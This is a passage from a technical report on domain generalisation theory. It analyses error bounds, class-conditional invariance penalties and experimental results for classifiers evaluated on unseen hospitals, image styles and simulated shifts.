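This is consistent with the linear count above because the two models differ in what each new source reveals. Wu and colleagues give every domain the same noise covariance, so each new source reveals a single shift vector per class. Chen and colleagues assume that the spurious covariance in each source contains an independent random matrix that affects every direction. Any two sources then differ in almost every spurious direction, so a spurious direction is very unlikely to agree across a group of sources by chance. The scanner example violates this assumption because using the same scanner makes sharpness agree across the three hospitals.

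The theorem also assumes unlimited data from every source, a linear mixture and a known number of invariant dimensions. The paper notes that a simple algorithm succeeds in the same model with a constant number of sources, but calls it extremely brittle. The small number of sources required is therefore largely due to the model. The paper also acknowledges that, on images of digits, its matching stage would not extract features informative about the label.

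Two lower bounds show that some methods can fail under this model. Both use targets that keep each source's covariances but reverse the means of its spurious features. *Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), which trains on the source data with no invariance penalty, can fail when there are at most d_s sources, because a linear classifier must then rely more on the spurious features than on the invariant ones to exceed a certain accuracy on every source. Such a classifier misclassifies at least half of the examples in every such target. Invariant risk minimisation can also fail when the spurious means are linearly independent, because some purely spurious feature then satisfies its requirement in every source.

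### Features that agree only in the sources

The scanner example is a case of a general problem, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity*, build into a theory. They sort features into three groups:

- *domain-invariant* features have the same distribution in all sources and all possible targets;
- *spurious invariant* features have the same distribution in all sources but a different one in some target;
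- *domain-variant* features differ between at least two sources.

Source data can identify the third group but, by definition, cannot separate the first from the second. The paper illustrates the second group with sources in which every cat is black and every dog is white, and a target in which the colours are reversed.

Theorem 2 has a separate term for each way that features can go wrong:

R_T(h) ≤ Σ_m π_m R_m(h) + C [(V_T + V + S)/3 + labelling gap].

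Here C is a constant that depends on the loss and equals 1 for the 0–1 loss. The other terms are:

- V is the largest divergence between two sources on the domain-variant features;
- V_T is the divergence on those features between the target and the nearest member of a reference set around the sources, similar to the set O of Sicilia and colleagues;
- S concerns the spurious invariant features, and multiplies the largest gap between their source and target densities by the largest total output that a classifier can produce from those features alone.

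Aligning the sources can remove V and V_T, but not S. Reducing S requires new sources in which the features that contribute to it vary. For example, adding white cats to the training data would move colour into the third group, where alignment can deal with it. Source variety and alignment are therefore complementary in this theory.

The theorem is false as stated, though the argument is sensible, and the cats and dogs are a counterexample. The paper groups features by their pooled distributions, one feature at a time. If cats and dogs are equally common, half the animals in the sources are black, and so are half the animals in the target. Colour therefore counts as domain-invariant, and so does body shape. The other two groups are empty, so V_T, V and S are all 0. The labelling gap is also 0, because shape determines the label in the same way in every domain. The rule "black means cat" has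 a source risk of 0, so the theorem limits its target risk to 0, but its actual target risk is 1.

If the groups are defined class by class, colour falls into the group intended in the paper, because cats change from black to white. In this report's notation, a map that uses colour then has κ = 0 and Ψ = 1. The theorem would also need a condition on the classifier, because the theorem evaluates the classifier on each group of features with the other groups set to 0. A classifier that depends on the product of two features can output 0 in every such test, yet its output can still change when one of the features shifts.

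The theorem also assumes that the domain-invariant features determine the label with certainty. In the hospital case, features that never change would have to identify every tumour without error. If all hospitals also share the labelling rule and the joint distribution of those features, they must all have the same proportion of tumour patches, so label shift is impossible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge one limitation of the assumption, which is that it leaves out features that vary between domains but still help prediction.

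### Treating domains as a sample

All of these results concern a particular target and need an assumption that relates it to the sources. Another approach assumes, as Dong and colleagues do, that all domains are drawn independently from one distribution, and bounds the average risk over that distribution. Deshmukh, Lei and colleagues extend this formulation from two classes to many in *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019), and credit Blanchard and colleagues with introducing it in 2011.

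The number of domains then acts as a sample size. If a classifier is chosen independently of the sources and its risk on each source is known exactly, those M risks are independent draws between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average risk over all domains exceeds the mean of these M risks by at most √(log(1/δ)/(2M)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

| Source domains | Allowance at 95% confidence |
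|---|---|
| 3 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 600 | 0.05 |

More patches from the same three hospitals would not reduce the 0.71. The bound of Deshmukh and colleagues has the same structure and also covers classifiers trained on the sources with their kernel method. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows. The other part depends only on the number of domains, M, and shrinks like 1/√M, apart from logarithmic factors. For common losses, the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

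The classifier takes two inputs, an example and the distribution of the unlabelled batch it came from. It therefore adjusts to a new hospital without retraining, but it needs a batch of that hospital's patches before it can classify any of them.

They point out that, given enough domains, this approach can reach the best possible risk without any assumption about how the domains are related. But that risk is an average, and it may be high. It is 1/2 in the earlier example of two equally likely domains with opposite labels. Even an average risk of 0.05 allows one hospital in ten to have a risk of 0.5.

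Random domains also allow a direct comparison of κ and Ψ. Suppose that, for one class, a feature chosen in advance is normal with variance 1 and its mean varies randomly between domains. With threshold heads, Ψ exceeds κ exactly when the target's mean lies outside the range of the source means. The target's mean is equally likely to have any rank among the M + 1 means, so this happens with probability 2/(M + 1), which is 1/2 for three sources and 1/20 for 39. The calculation fails if training selected the feature because it agreed across those same sources, as in the example where κ was 0 and Ψ averaged 0.30.

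Wang and colleagues reject this approach because they consider a probability distribution over all possible domains hard to define rigorously. This is not a serious obstacle, because probability distributions over spaces of distributions are standard in statistics. Whether real targets are random draws is a harder question. Koh and colleagues chose their fifth hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive, and a bound on the average error over hospitals gives little information about the error at one chosen for being unusual.

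## The argument from the bound to an invariance penalty

Many papers on domain generalisation justify a penalty on differences between the sources by citing a bound on target error. Wu and colleagues designed their method to minimise the bound in Theorem 6.A, which consists of the weighted source risk, the error in the weights and Ψ. But training without target labels can't lower Ψ directly, only the source-to-source divergence κ, so the argument for the penalty needs several steps that the theorem doesn't supply.

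### The penalty as a training algorithm

The basic method is the *conditional invariant penalty*, which is also the first of the three stages behind Theorem 6.B. It chooses φ and g to minimise

(1/M) Σ_m ℓ_m(g∘φ) + Λ(φ),

where ℓ_m is the average training loss on source m and Λ is the penalty defined for Theorem 6.B. Apart from a constant factor, Λ is the strength α times the mean distance D between two sources' features of the same class, over all classes and pairs of sources. No term involves the target, so the method works without any target data.

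At each training step, the algorithm draws a small batch of examples from every source, computes their features, groups them by class and source, and measures the distances between groups of the same class. It then changes the network's parameters slightly to lower the total.

**With the maximum mean discrepancy.** Suppose a batch contains two tumour patches from each of two hospitals, and φ produces a single feature. With the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the average similarity within each hospital is 0.803, counting each patch's similarity to itself, and the average similarity between hospitals is 0.587. The squared MMD is therefore 2 × 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 = 0.432. A gradient step of size 0.1 on the features has this effect:

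| | Features, hospital A | Features, hospital B | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 0.43 |
| After | 0.01 and 1.06 | 0.94 and 1.99 | 0.36 |

The hospitals' features move towards each other. A real network can't move individual features freely, because all patches share the parameters of φ and the classification loss also affects them.

Li and colleagues use nearly the same penalty in their kernel method. For each class, they average the squared distance from each source's mean embedding to the mean of those embeddings. This average is half the mean squared MMD over all ordered pairs of sources, including each source paired with itself, so the two penalties differ only by a constant factor.

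**With class-wise discriminators.** Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks*, give each class its own discriminator, which receives the features of that class and outputs a probability for each source. One training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the features of the batch. Send each example to the head and to the discriminator for its own class.
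2. Update each discriminator to raise the log-probability it gives to the correct source.
3. Update φ to lower that log-probability, and update φ and g together to lower the classification loss.

For a fixed φ, the best discriminator gives source m the probability p_m(z) / Σ_k p_k(z), where p_m is the density of the class's features in source m. Adding up each source's average log-probability gives −M log M plus M times the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these densities. This total is lowest when the class has the same feature distribution in every source.

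For example, suppose 30% of normal patches are dark in one source hospital and 70% in another. The best discriminator reaches a total of −1.22. If φ discarded colour, the total would fall to −2 log 2 = −1.39. The result depends on the discriminator being optimal, because a poorly trained one also has a low total even when the hospitals differ.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The bound does not determine α, because the penalty measures a substitute for κ and the rate at which Ψ falls with κ depends on the target.

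One common approach, used by Guo, Qi and Shi (2023) in *DomainDrop*, is to hold out some examples from every source and choose the model that classifies them best. These examples show whether the penalty lowers source accuracy, but they can't show any benefit on a new domain, so this method tends to favour a small α.

Another approach is to hold out one source at a time, train on the others with several values of α, and keep the value with the best average result on the held-out sources. Yeom and colleagues build this idea into training, using each source in turn as the unseen domain. Holding out sources requires more computation and leaves fewer sources to compare. It also can't reveal a change that none of the sources exhibit. If all three hospitals own the same scanner, holding one out gives no information about a new scanner.

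### The argument in five steps

The case for the penalty can be laid out as follows:

1. The bound holds.
2. The penalty lowers the true κ, not just its measured value on training batches.
3. Lowering κ lowers Ψ.
4. The source risk rises by less than Ψ falls.
5. A lower bound means a lower target error.

Theorem 6.A establishes the first step for the 0–1 loss. Networks train on cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, but this also bounds the 0–1 risk. A network that outputs class probabilities and picks the most probable class can be wrong only if the correct class has probability at most 1/2. The cross-entropy on each misclassified example is therefore at least log 2, and the risk is at most the average cross-entropy divided by log 2. For example, a source cross-entropy of 0.10 guarantees a source risk of at most about 0.144. Training with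 the wrong class weights still adds the weight-error term to the bound.

### Whether the penalty lowers the true κ

The penalty is an average, while κ is a maximum. Suppose there are five sources and three classes, D is the G-divergence, and training has reduced the penalty to 0.01 with α = 1. Then κ could still be 0.09, because all the remaining divergence might come from one class in one source. The usual substitutes for the G-divergence can also be small when the G-divergence itself is large.

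Batches can also be too small to make the comparisons. Guo and colleagues use batches of 128 images, and one of their benchmarks, OfficeHome, has 65 classes. With three sources, there are 195 combinations of class and source. If each image were equally likely to fall in any of them, only about 23% of the comparisons would have at least one image on each side.

To limit overfitting on rare classes, Li and colleagues add a discriminator for all classes together, with every class weighted equally. This discriminator uses more data than one trained on a single class, but it can miss differences that cancel between classes.

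The best reply is that labelled source data can settle whether the agreement between sources is an accident of the training batches. An analyst can train new discriminators for each class on held-out source examples and test them on further examples. If they can't distinguish the sources, the agreement probably isn't an accident. More data also helps because, by Proposition 7, the measured penalty of truly invariant features shrinks towards 0.

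### Whether lowering κ lowers Ψ

A small κ carries over to the target only under further conditions, for example that the target's shift is a combination of shifts seen among the sources.

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2020), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, object that a model can satisfy class-conditional invariance and still fail on a new domain, because classes contain different kinds of objects. As an invented example, suppose tumours come in two subtypes. Only subtype I ever stains dark, and normal patches never do.

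| | Share of tumours that are subtype I | Share of subtype I that is dark | Share of all tumours that is dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Source B | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Target | 40% | 50% | 20% |

Source B uses a stronger stain but has fewer subtype I tumours, and the two differences cancel, so κ is 0 for colour and φ can use it without penalty. The target has the weaker stain and the lower share of subtype I, so Ψ is 0.20. The rule "dark means tumour" misses 60% of tumours in each source and 80% in the target.

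The penalty can also cause the opposite mistake. It would push φ to discard a feature that identifies the subtype perfectly in every hospital, because the sources have different shares of each subtype.

Mahajan and colleagues propose a different condition, that inputs from the same object should have the same representation in every domain. If both hospitals stained neighbouring sections of the same tumours, comparing the pairs would reveal the change in stain. Such pairs are often unavailable, so they developed MatchDG to infer them. On two image datasets with known matches, MatchDG's ten best matches overlapped with the true ones by more than 50%.

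This does not contradict Theorem 6.A, since the example has a positive Ψ. Labelling the subtypes separately would also fix the problem, because the penalty would then compare subtype I with subtype I, but this requires knowing which subtypes matter.

*On Learning Domain-Invariant Representations for Transfer Learning with Multiple Sources*, by Phung and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that alignment helps with an unseen target. Training for low source loss alone pushes the features of different classes as far apart as possible. Phung and colleagues suggest that the sources then cover more of the feature space, which may improve the chance of overlap with an unseen target. This is a conjecture, and wider coverage helps only if the features of target examples are close to those of source examples of the same class.

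### What the penalty costs in source risk

Phung and colleagues also prove a trade-off theorem, which they read as a warning against too much alignment. It uses the *Hellinger loss*, the squared distance d_½² between the predicted and true class probabilities of an input. If each input has one correct label and the classifier gives a definite answer, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 4 for a wrong one. Let H_S and H_T be the average losses on the source mixture and the target. The first part of their Theorem 8 is

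d_½(class frequencies) ≤ √H_S + d_½(features) + √H_T,

where both distances compare the source mixture with the target, and the features are pooled over classes.

The proof follows the same steps as the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues, with Hellinger distances in place of Jensen–Shannon ones.

Suppose tumour makes up half the source patches and 20% of the target patches, so the left side is 0.453. If the pooled features match exactly and the source loss is 0, H_T must be at least 0.205, so the target risk must be at least 0.051. The earlier direct count gives a much stronger lower bound on the target risk, 0.30. Phung and colleagues conclude that there is a "sweet spot" for alignment, but the theorem doesn't show where it is.

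The theorem is a good objection to penalties on pooled features but a weak one to class-conditional penalties. For example, a class-conditional penalty is zero for a feature that equals the correct label. The pooled distributions of that feature differ by 0.453, exactly as much as the class frequencies do, so the inequality allows zero error.

The main drawback of a class-wise penalty is that it can remove useful features that vary between sources. Suppose a classifier's only input is colour and both classes are equally frequent. Tumour patches are dark 90% of the time in both sources, while normal patches are dark 30% of the time in source A and 70% in source B. The rule "dark means tumour" has a risk of 0.20 in A and 0.40 in B, an average of 0.30. If φ discards colour, κ falls from 0.40 to 0 but the source risk rises to 0.50. With the G-divergence as D, the penalty for using colour is 0.1α,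 so training discards colour once α exceeds 2.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers based on conditionally invariant features are often conservative for this reason. Their Proposition 10 gives conditions under which the cost is small. There are two equally frequent classes and p features with independent normal noise. In units of the noise's standard deviation, the class means are ξ and −ξ for every feature in source 1. The first d features shift at random in the target, and the other p − d are stable. The proposition compares the best conditionally invariant classifier with the best linear classifier for the target. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference in target risk is at most

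c (√d + √log(1/δ)) exp(−ξ²(p − d)/8),

where c depends only on ξ and the size of the target shifts.

A simpler argument gives a stronger result. The invariant classifier adds up the stable features, and its risk is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds ξ√(p − d), which is at most ½ exp(−ξ²(p − d)/2). The difference between two risks can't exceed the larger one, so the same bound applies to the difference without another term. The difference vanishes because the stable features alone are enough to classify almost perfectly.

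The next table uses ξ = 0.5 and ten changing features, whose shifts have a standard deviation of 0.5. The last column is for a target with shifts of typical size.

| Stable features | Risk using stable features only | Risk of the best classifier for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.159 | 0.015 |
| 16 | 0.023 | 0.003 |
| 36 | 0.001 | 0.0002 |

The proposition depends heavily on the assumption that the noise is independent across features. If the noise in every pair of stable features had a correlation of 0.5, the risk using stable features alone would stay above 0.23 however many there were. Thirty-six measurements of the same cell nuclei may be closer to this case than to independence.

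### A smaller bound with a larger target error

The colour example also shows what is wrong with the last step of the argument. Suppose the target is a hospital where a share q of normal patches is dark, with q between 0.3 and 0.7, and everything else is as in the sources. We can then compare the colour rule with a classifier that always gives the same answer.

| | Colour rule | Constant answer |
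|---|---|---|
| Average source risk | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ψ when q = 0.3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bound when q = 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Target risk when q = 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The constant answer has the smaller bound but more than twice the target error. Other values of q between these limits give similar results. The colour rule's risk is never above 0.40 and its bound is never below 0.50, so the bound is never smaller for the better classifier.

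Defenders can reply, with some justification, that a bound is meant to give a guarantee, not to rank classifiers. If we know only that Ψ is at most 0.40 for colour, the target might be a hospital where only half of tumour patches and 70% of normal ones are dark. The colour rule's risk there is 0.60 and the constant answer does better, so someone who cares only about the worst case might reasonably prefer the constant answer.

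However, choosing φ and g to minimise a bound ranks classifiers by that bound. If bounds shouldn't be used to rank classifiers, a bound can't be the reason for choosing the penalised one. The worst-case defence is more consistent, but here it means accepting 0.10 to 0.30 of extra risk at every hospital between the two sources to lower the worst possible risk from 0.60 to 0.50. It also requires a believable limit on Ψ, because without one the guaranteed level of risk is unknown.

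### How papers use the bounds

*DomainDrop* (2023) is a typical case. A discriminator predicts each image's source domain from the *channels* of a network layer, which are the separate feature maps that the layer produces. Training then randomly switches off about a third of these channels. Channels that contribute most to the prediction are more likely to be switched off. All channels are active when the trained network classifies new images.

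Guo and colleagues justify this with a version of the older mixture bound on pooled features, with a joint error in place of the labelling gap. They argue that dropping channels lowers the distance between sources but only "potentially" lowers the distance to the target. They don't address the joint error. The theorem holds for any classifier and doesn't mention dropping channels. Only an informal argument connects it to the method, though the abstract describes the result as a proof that the method lowers the bound.

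The bound's distance compares one channel at a time, so the square example from Johansson and colleagues is a counterexample here too. If two channels each output one coordinate, the distance and the joint error are both 0, but the rule "left means 1" fails on the target. The inequality therefore needs a further condition on how the loss depends on the channels.

Guo and colleagues measured the divergences, which few papers do. The table shows their results on PACS, including average accuracy on the unseen style. MixStyle, FACT, RSC and PLACE are earlier methods, and the divergences are in the paper's own units.

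| Method | Divergence between sources | Divergence from sources to target | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 9.38 | 7.25 | 81.0% |
| MixStyle | 7.53 | 6.23 | 83.7% |
| FACT | 9.00 | 7.27 | 84.5% |
| RSC | 8.81 | 7.20 | 85.2% |
| PLACE | 6.45 | 6.17 | 84.5% |
| DomainDrop | 5.15 | 4.09 | 86.7% |

DomainDrop lowers both divergences by about 44% and has the highest accuracy, which fits the argument. But RSC and FACT gain about four points while barely changing either divergence, so something else must explain most of their improvement. It might explain part of DomainDrop's as well.

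More recent papers follow the same pattern. *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* (2025) starts with one source and creates more by altering the appearance of its images. It then assumes the unseen target is a mixture of these sources, which makes the distance to the target 0. This is a strong assumption, because a mixture of altered copies contains only scenes from the original source. It also weakens the argument for alignment, because a bound for such a target doesn't need a term for the distance between sources if the labelling rule is the same everywhere.

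Yeom and colleagues (2026) train with a classification loss plus the alignment loss from their bound, although the diameter term makes that bound hold whatever the alignment loss is. They prove that the alignment loss after each training step on the sources is below a limit based on the combined loss. This does not establish their claim that each step reduces the alignment loss. Suppose the classification loss is 0.9, the alignment loss is 0.1 and both have weight 1. If the lowest possible combined loss is 0.2 and a step removes half the excess, the limit is 0.6, so the alignment loss could rise from 0.1 to 0.6 without violating the result.

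| Paper | Terms left for training to lower | Terms left alone or assumed away |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Source risk; distance between sources | Joint error; distance to the target, which may or may not fall |
| *Prototypical Progressive Alignment and Reweighting for Generalizable Semantic Segmentation* | Source risk; distance between sources | Distance to the target, set to 0; differences in labelling, which have no term |
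| Yeom and colleagues | Source loss of each class; alignment loss | Diameter of the feature space; distance from the target to the source mixture |

Training lowers the terms that involve only the sources, while the terms that involve the target depend on assumptions. A bound with this structure can support different methods. *Negatives-Dominant Contrastive Learning for Generalization in Imbalanced Domains* also starts from a bound with a divergence between inputs, but its method avoids aligning the inputs and instead encourages consistent predictions across domains.

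### Using the features that change

A learner can use features that change between domains to work out what kind of domain the target is, instead of discarding them. Suppose some scanners produce inverted images, so that tumour tissue is dark at some hospitals and pale at others. Conditionally invariant features then can't include brightness. But if the background of the slide is also inverted, the learner can tell from a batch of unlabelled patches which type of scanner the hospital has, and choose the matching classifier.

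Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, develop a method along these lines. It trains one feature map for content and another for style, and fits a separate classifier on the content features of each source. For a new domain, it proceeds in three steps:

1. Compute the style features of a set of unlabelled target inputs.
2. Measure the Wasserstein distance d_m between the target's style distribution and that of each source, and keep the K nearest sources.
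3. Give each of them a weight proportional to exp(−d_m/τ), where τ is a constant, and average the outputs of their classifiers with these weights.

The network's parameters stay fixed, but the method needs target inputs before it can choose the weights. It still relies partly on invariance, since training uses a discriminator to remove information about the source from the content features.

The central assumption is that domains with similar styles have similar rules for predicting the label from content. Under this and other conditions, Jiang and colleagues bound the error of the averaged classifier's parameters. One term comes from fitting the source classifiers, another from estimating the style distributions, and a third from the distance between the target and its nearest sources. The third term is proportional to (K/M)^(1/k), where k is the number of dimensions in which domains vary.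 With M = 64 sources and K = 1, this factor is 0.125 for two dimensions and 0.66 for ten. Halving it in ten dimensions takes 1,024 times as many sources, so this approach also needs many sources when domains vary in many ways.

They also compare the method with a single fixed rule in a model where one number c describes each domain. If the target has c = 0.9, the fixed rule suits c = 0.5, and the sources' weighted average is 0.8, then the reweighted classifier's excess risk is at most (0.1/0.4)² = 1/16 of the fixed rule's, times a constant that depends on the curvature of the loss. The comparison assumes that the content features are known and that the fixed rule is wrong for the target. If the target were at c = 0.55, the fixed rule would be hard to improve on.

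On a satellite-image benchmark, the method was 50.2% accurate, compared with 46.7% for ERM. Equal weights for all source classifiers gave 49.7%, so style matching accounted for only 0.5 points of the gain. The weights mattered much more on wildlife photographs, where each camera location counts as a domain. Accuracy there was 61.7% with style matching and 44.4% with equal weights. However, another method that adapts to unlabelled target data did better when every species counted equally.

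Reweighting replaces the assumption that Ψ is small with the assumption that similar styles imply similar rules. Unlabelled data can't confirm the new assumption either, because the method would give the same weights to two targets with identical inputs and opposite labels.

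## What experiments show about class-conditional penalties

Experiments can partly answer whether features that agree across the sources also agree in the target. Simulations provide the clearest evidence because the experimenter decides which features stay the same. With real images, nobody knows in advance whether useful invariant features exist. If a penalty doesn't help, such features may not exist, or training may have failed to find them.

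### Simulations where the invariances are known

Wu and colleagues simulated four kinds of shift with their anticausal model. The two classes are equally frequent in every source, and each domain has 1,000 examples. Each feature is its class mean plus normal noise, and the two class means differ slightly. *Stable* features have the same distribution within each class in every domain. *Shifting* features move by the same amount in both classes, and that amount varies between domains. *Reversing* features swap the two class means in some domains.

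| Design | Sources | Stable features | Shifting features | Reversing features | Target class frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 50% and 50% |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 90% and 10% |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 50% and 50% |
| 4 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 70% and 30% |

The next table shows the target accuracy (%) of linear classifiers and its spread over ten simulated datasets. Marginal matching looks for features whose pooled distribution is the same in one source and in the unlabelled target data. The last row uses target labels for training, so it is a reference.

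| Method | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on all sources | 54.4 ± 10.2 | 58.6 ± 29.3 | 75.3 ± 7.7 | 78.9 ± 6.8 |
| ERM with reweighting | 52.4 ± 10.4 | 54.1 ± 37.7 | 75.1 ± 8.9 | 79.2 ± 4.8 |
| Marginal matching, one source | 87.6 ± 1.5 | 62.0 ± 2.9 | 34.5 ± 14.9 | 35.3 ± 14.6 |
| Class-conditional penalty | 55.9 ± 12.0 | 75.7 ± 6.5 | 81.8 ± 1.3 | 82.1 ± 1.2 |
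| Penalty with reweighting | 54.0 ± 11.8 | 90.4 ± 0.8 | 81.2 ± 4.1 | 83.8 ± 2.2 |
| Training on labelled target data | 89.0 ± 0.7 | 92.9 ± 1.0 | 97.9 ± 0.4 | 96.9 ± 0.7 |

In Design 1, a classifier trained with the penalty does little better than guessing. The three sources span only two of the ten dimensions of shift, so the penalty leaves the classifier free to use the other eight, and the target shifts every feature by eight times the standard deviation of the noise. Marginal matching succeeds because it uses the target's inputs and can cancel this shift. Because the class frequencies are equal and no features reverse, matching the pooled features also matches the features of each class.

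Wu and colleagues describe this design as having no conditionally invariant components. None of the ten individual features is conditionally invariant, but some combinations of them are. The four domains differ along three directions in total, so any combination of features at right angles to all three is conditionally invariant. A classifier based on such combinations would be about 85% accurate. The penalty does not find them because they cannot be identified from the source domains alone.

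In Design 2, which has eleven sources and six shifting features, the penalty works as intended. A threshold halfway between the class means on the three stable features classifies 75.6% of examples in either class correctly, and the classifier trained with the penalty reaches 75.7%.

With the penalty, reweighting raises target accuracy to 90.4%, only slightly above the 90% from always predicting the common class. The reweighted classifier is right on only 50.3% of the balanced source data, so it must predict the common class almost every time. Its target accuracy is still close to 90.8%, the highest the stable features allow. Without the penalty, reweighting gives 54.1%, with a spread of 37.7 points, so some classifiers were right on nearly all of the target data and others on very little of it.

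Design 4 is a better test of the weights because always predicting the same class scores only 70%. Reweighting raises the accuracy of the classifier trained with the penalty from 82.1% to 83.8%, and the highest accuracy possible using stable features alone is 84.4%.

In Design 3, the reversing features have a quarter of the noise of the others, so they are the best predictors within any one source. Wu and colleagues deliberately gave marginal matching a source in which these features point the opposite way from the target. Marginal matching uses pooled features, so it cannot detect the reversal, as with the swapped normal distributions, and accuracy falls to 34.5%. The class-conditional penalty compares sources in which the reversing features point in opposite directions, and it gives those features little weight. It reaches 81.8% accuracy, close to the 82.1% that the six stable features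 allow.

However, much of the difference comes from the number of sources. Marginal matching with all eleven sources scores 82.0%, probably because a classifier that relies on reversing features can no longer have a low source risk. The fairest baseline for the penalty is ERM on the same sources, which scores 6.5 points lower.

The best result in this design, 85.4%, comes from a hybrid that Wu and colleagues call JointDIP. It first learns features with the penalty, then looks for further features whose joint distribution with the first set is the same in one source and in the target. This requirement excludes a reversing feature, because its relation to the first set changes, but can keep useful features that shift.

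These results also depend on target labels, because Wu and colleagues used labels for 10% of the target examples to choose the strength of the penalty. A learner in domain generalisation has no target labels. In design 2, choosing the strength separately for each simulated dataset raised the accuracy of the penalty method from 75.7% to 79.3%, and that of invariant risk minimisation from 71.9% to 86.7%. These changes are as large as many of the differences between methods.

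### How accuracy depends on the number of sources

Another simulation varies the number of sources, using five stable features and five shifting ones. Each source moves every shifting feature by 1 or −1, and the target moves them all by 2. Classes are balanced in every domain.

| Sources | Source accuracy, linear | Target accuracy, linear | Target accuracy, two-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.1% | 50.6% | 50.8% |
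| 4 | 82.4% | 62.3% | 55.5% |
| 6 | 80.6% | 72.2% | – |
| 7 | 80.0% | 78.6% | – |
| 8 | – | – | 63.8% |
| 16 | – | – | 76.4% |
| 32 | – | – | 78.4% |

Spanning five dimensions of shift takes at least six sources. With seven, the linear classifier does nearly as well on the target as on the sources. The network needs many more sources because it can find nonlinear features that happen to agree across a few combinations of shifts but not others. Thirty-two sources cover every combination of signs across the five dimensions.

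The same figures give a lower bound on Ψ by Theorem 6.A. The bound is 0.345 with two sources, even though training penalised differences between those sources, and only 0.014 with seven.

### Altered digits and faces

Wu and colleagues also altered real images so that they would know what changed. In one task, a network separates the digits 0–4 from 5–9. The five sources and the target rotate the digits by different angles, and a white bar in the corner appears mostly on images of one class in half of the domains and mostly on images of the other class in the rest. The network scores 89.1% on the target when trained with the penalty and 88.7% when trained by ERM on all sources, each with a spread of about two points.

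Six further designs use three sources of 20,000 images each, and the task is to recognise whether a celebrity is smiling. The designs vary the correlation between smiling and the photo being in colour. They also vary either the correlation between smiling and an open mouth or the share of smiling faces.

| Design | ERM on all sources | Class-conditional penalty |
|---|---|---|
| I | 77.2% | 76.6% |
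| II | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| III | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| IV | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| V | 89.6% | 89.7% |
| VI | 93.1% | 93.3% |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.6 points. In design I, the penalty lowers source accuracy from 93.3% to 89.1%, so it does change the classifier, but it does not improve target accuracy. Tuning with target labels does not help the penalty here either.

### The hospital benchmark and DomainNet

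On the tumour benchmark Camelyon17, training with the penalty gives 71.1% ± 12.5 on the fifth hospital, compared with 70.3% ± 6.4 for ERM. Wu and colleagues took the ERM figure from the WILDS benchmark and did not rerun ERM themselves.

If the spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, the difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of 4.4. A 95% confidence interval for the penalty's advantage then runs from about −9 to +10 points, so the results are consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. Detecting a true difference of two points with 80% probability would take nearly 400 runs of each method. Even then, the result would apply to only one hospital, because repeated runs average out the randomness of training but not the effect of which hospital is the target.

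With the penalty, accuracy at the new hospital has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so two networks that differ only in their random starting point and order of training data will typically differ by about 14 points there. At the fourth hospital, which supplies the data for choosing models, the spread is only 1.2 points, so checking accuracy there gives anyone who plans to use such a classifier little warning of the instability.

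Methods that use unlabelled target patches do much better than the penalty. Marginal matching with all three sources reaches 81.2% when it uses 600,000 other patches from the fifth hospital, and 88.7% when it uses the test patches themselves without their labels. The joint method reaches 82.7% and 91.9% in the same two settings. The 600,000 patches come from different slides and contain far more normal tissue than the balanced test set, so matching pooled features to them introduces a mismatch in class frequencies, which is harmful according to the theory. Wu and colleagues also applied random colour changes to the training images for the matching methods but not for the penalty, which may explain part of the difference.

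DomainNet allows a more precise comparison. It contains pictures in six styles, and Wu and colleagues reduced its categories to two balanced classes, furniture and mammals. They trained on five styles and tested on the sixth, with ten runs for each target style.

| Target style | ERM on all sources | Class-conditional penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 89.9 ± 0.7 | 88.9 ± 1.7 | −1.0 |
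| Infographics | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 64.9 ± 1.0 | +0.2 |
| Paintings | 81.1 ± 1.3 | 79.5 ± 1.3 | −1.6 |
| Quick drawings | 69.6 ± 4.2 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | +0.9 |
| Photographs | 90.4 ± 2.8 | 91.0 ± 1.0 | +0.6 |
| Sketches | 87.3 ± 0.5 | 86.7 ± 1.2 | −0.6 |

Each method scores higher on three targets, and the penalty averages 0.25 points lower. The difference on paintings looks significant on its own, but not after correcting for six comparisons. If the spreads are again standard deviations, a 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −1.0 to +0.5. The penalty as Wu and colleagues tuned it is therefore unlikely to improve the average on these six targets by more than half a point. This result is much weaker evidence about other kinds of shift, because six styles are a small sample and any two targets share most of their training data.

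### Adding smoothness or variety

Shui and colleagues proposed that the feature map should be smooth as well as invariant. To test this, they mixed one image from each source into a new image and penalised the size of the feature map's derivatives at that image. They added this penalty to ERM and to three methods that seek different kinds of invariance, and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy without and with the penalty.

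| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.9 → 54.5 | 77.7 → 79.7 | 54.7 → 55.9 |
| Adversarial, pooled features | 51.1 → 55.7 | 79.2 → 81.6 | 56.1 → 58.3 |
| Adversarial, class-conditional | 52.2 → 57.7 | 80.3 → 83.3 | 56.3 → 59.1 |
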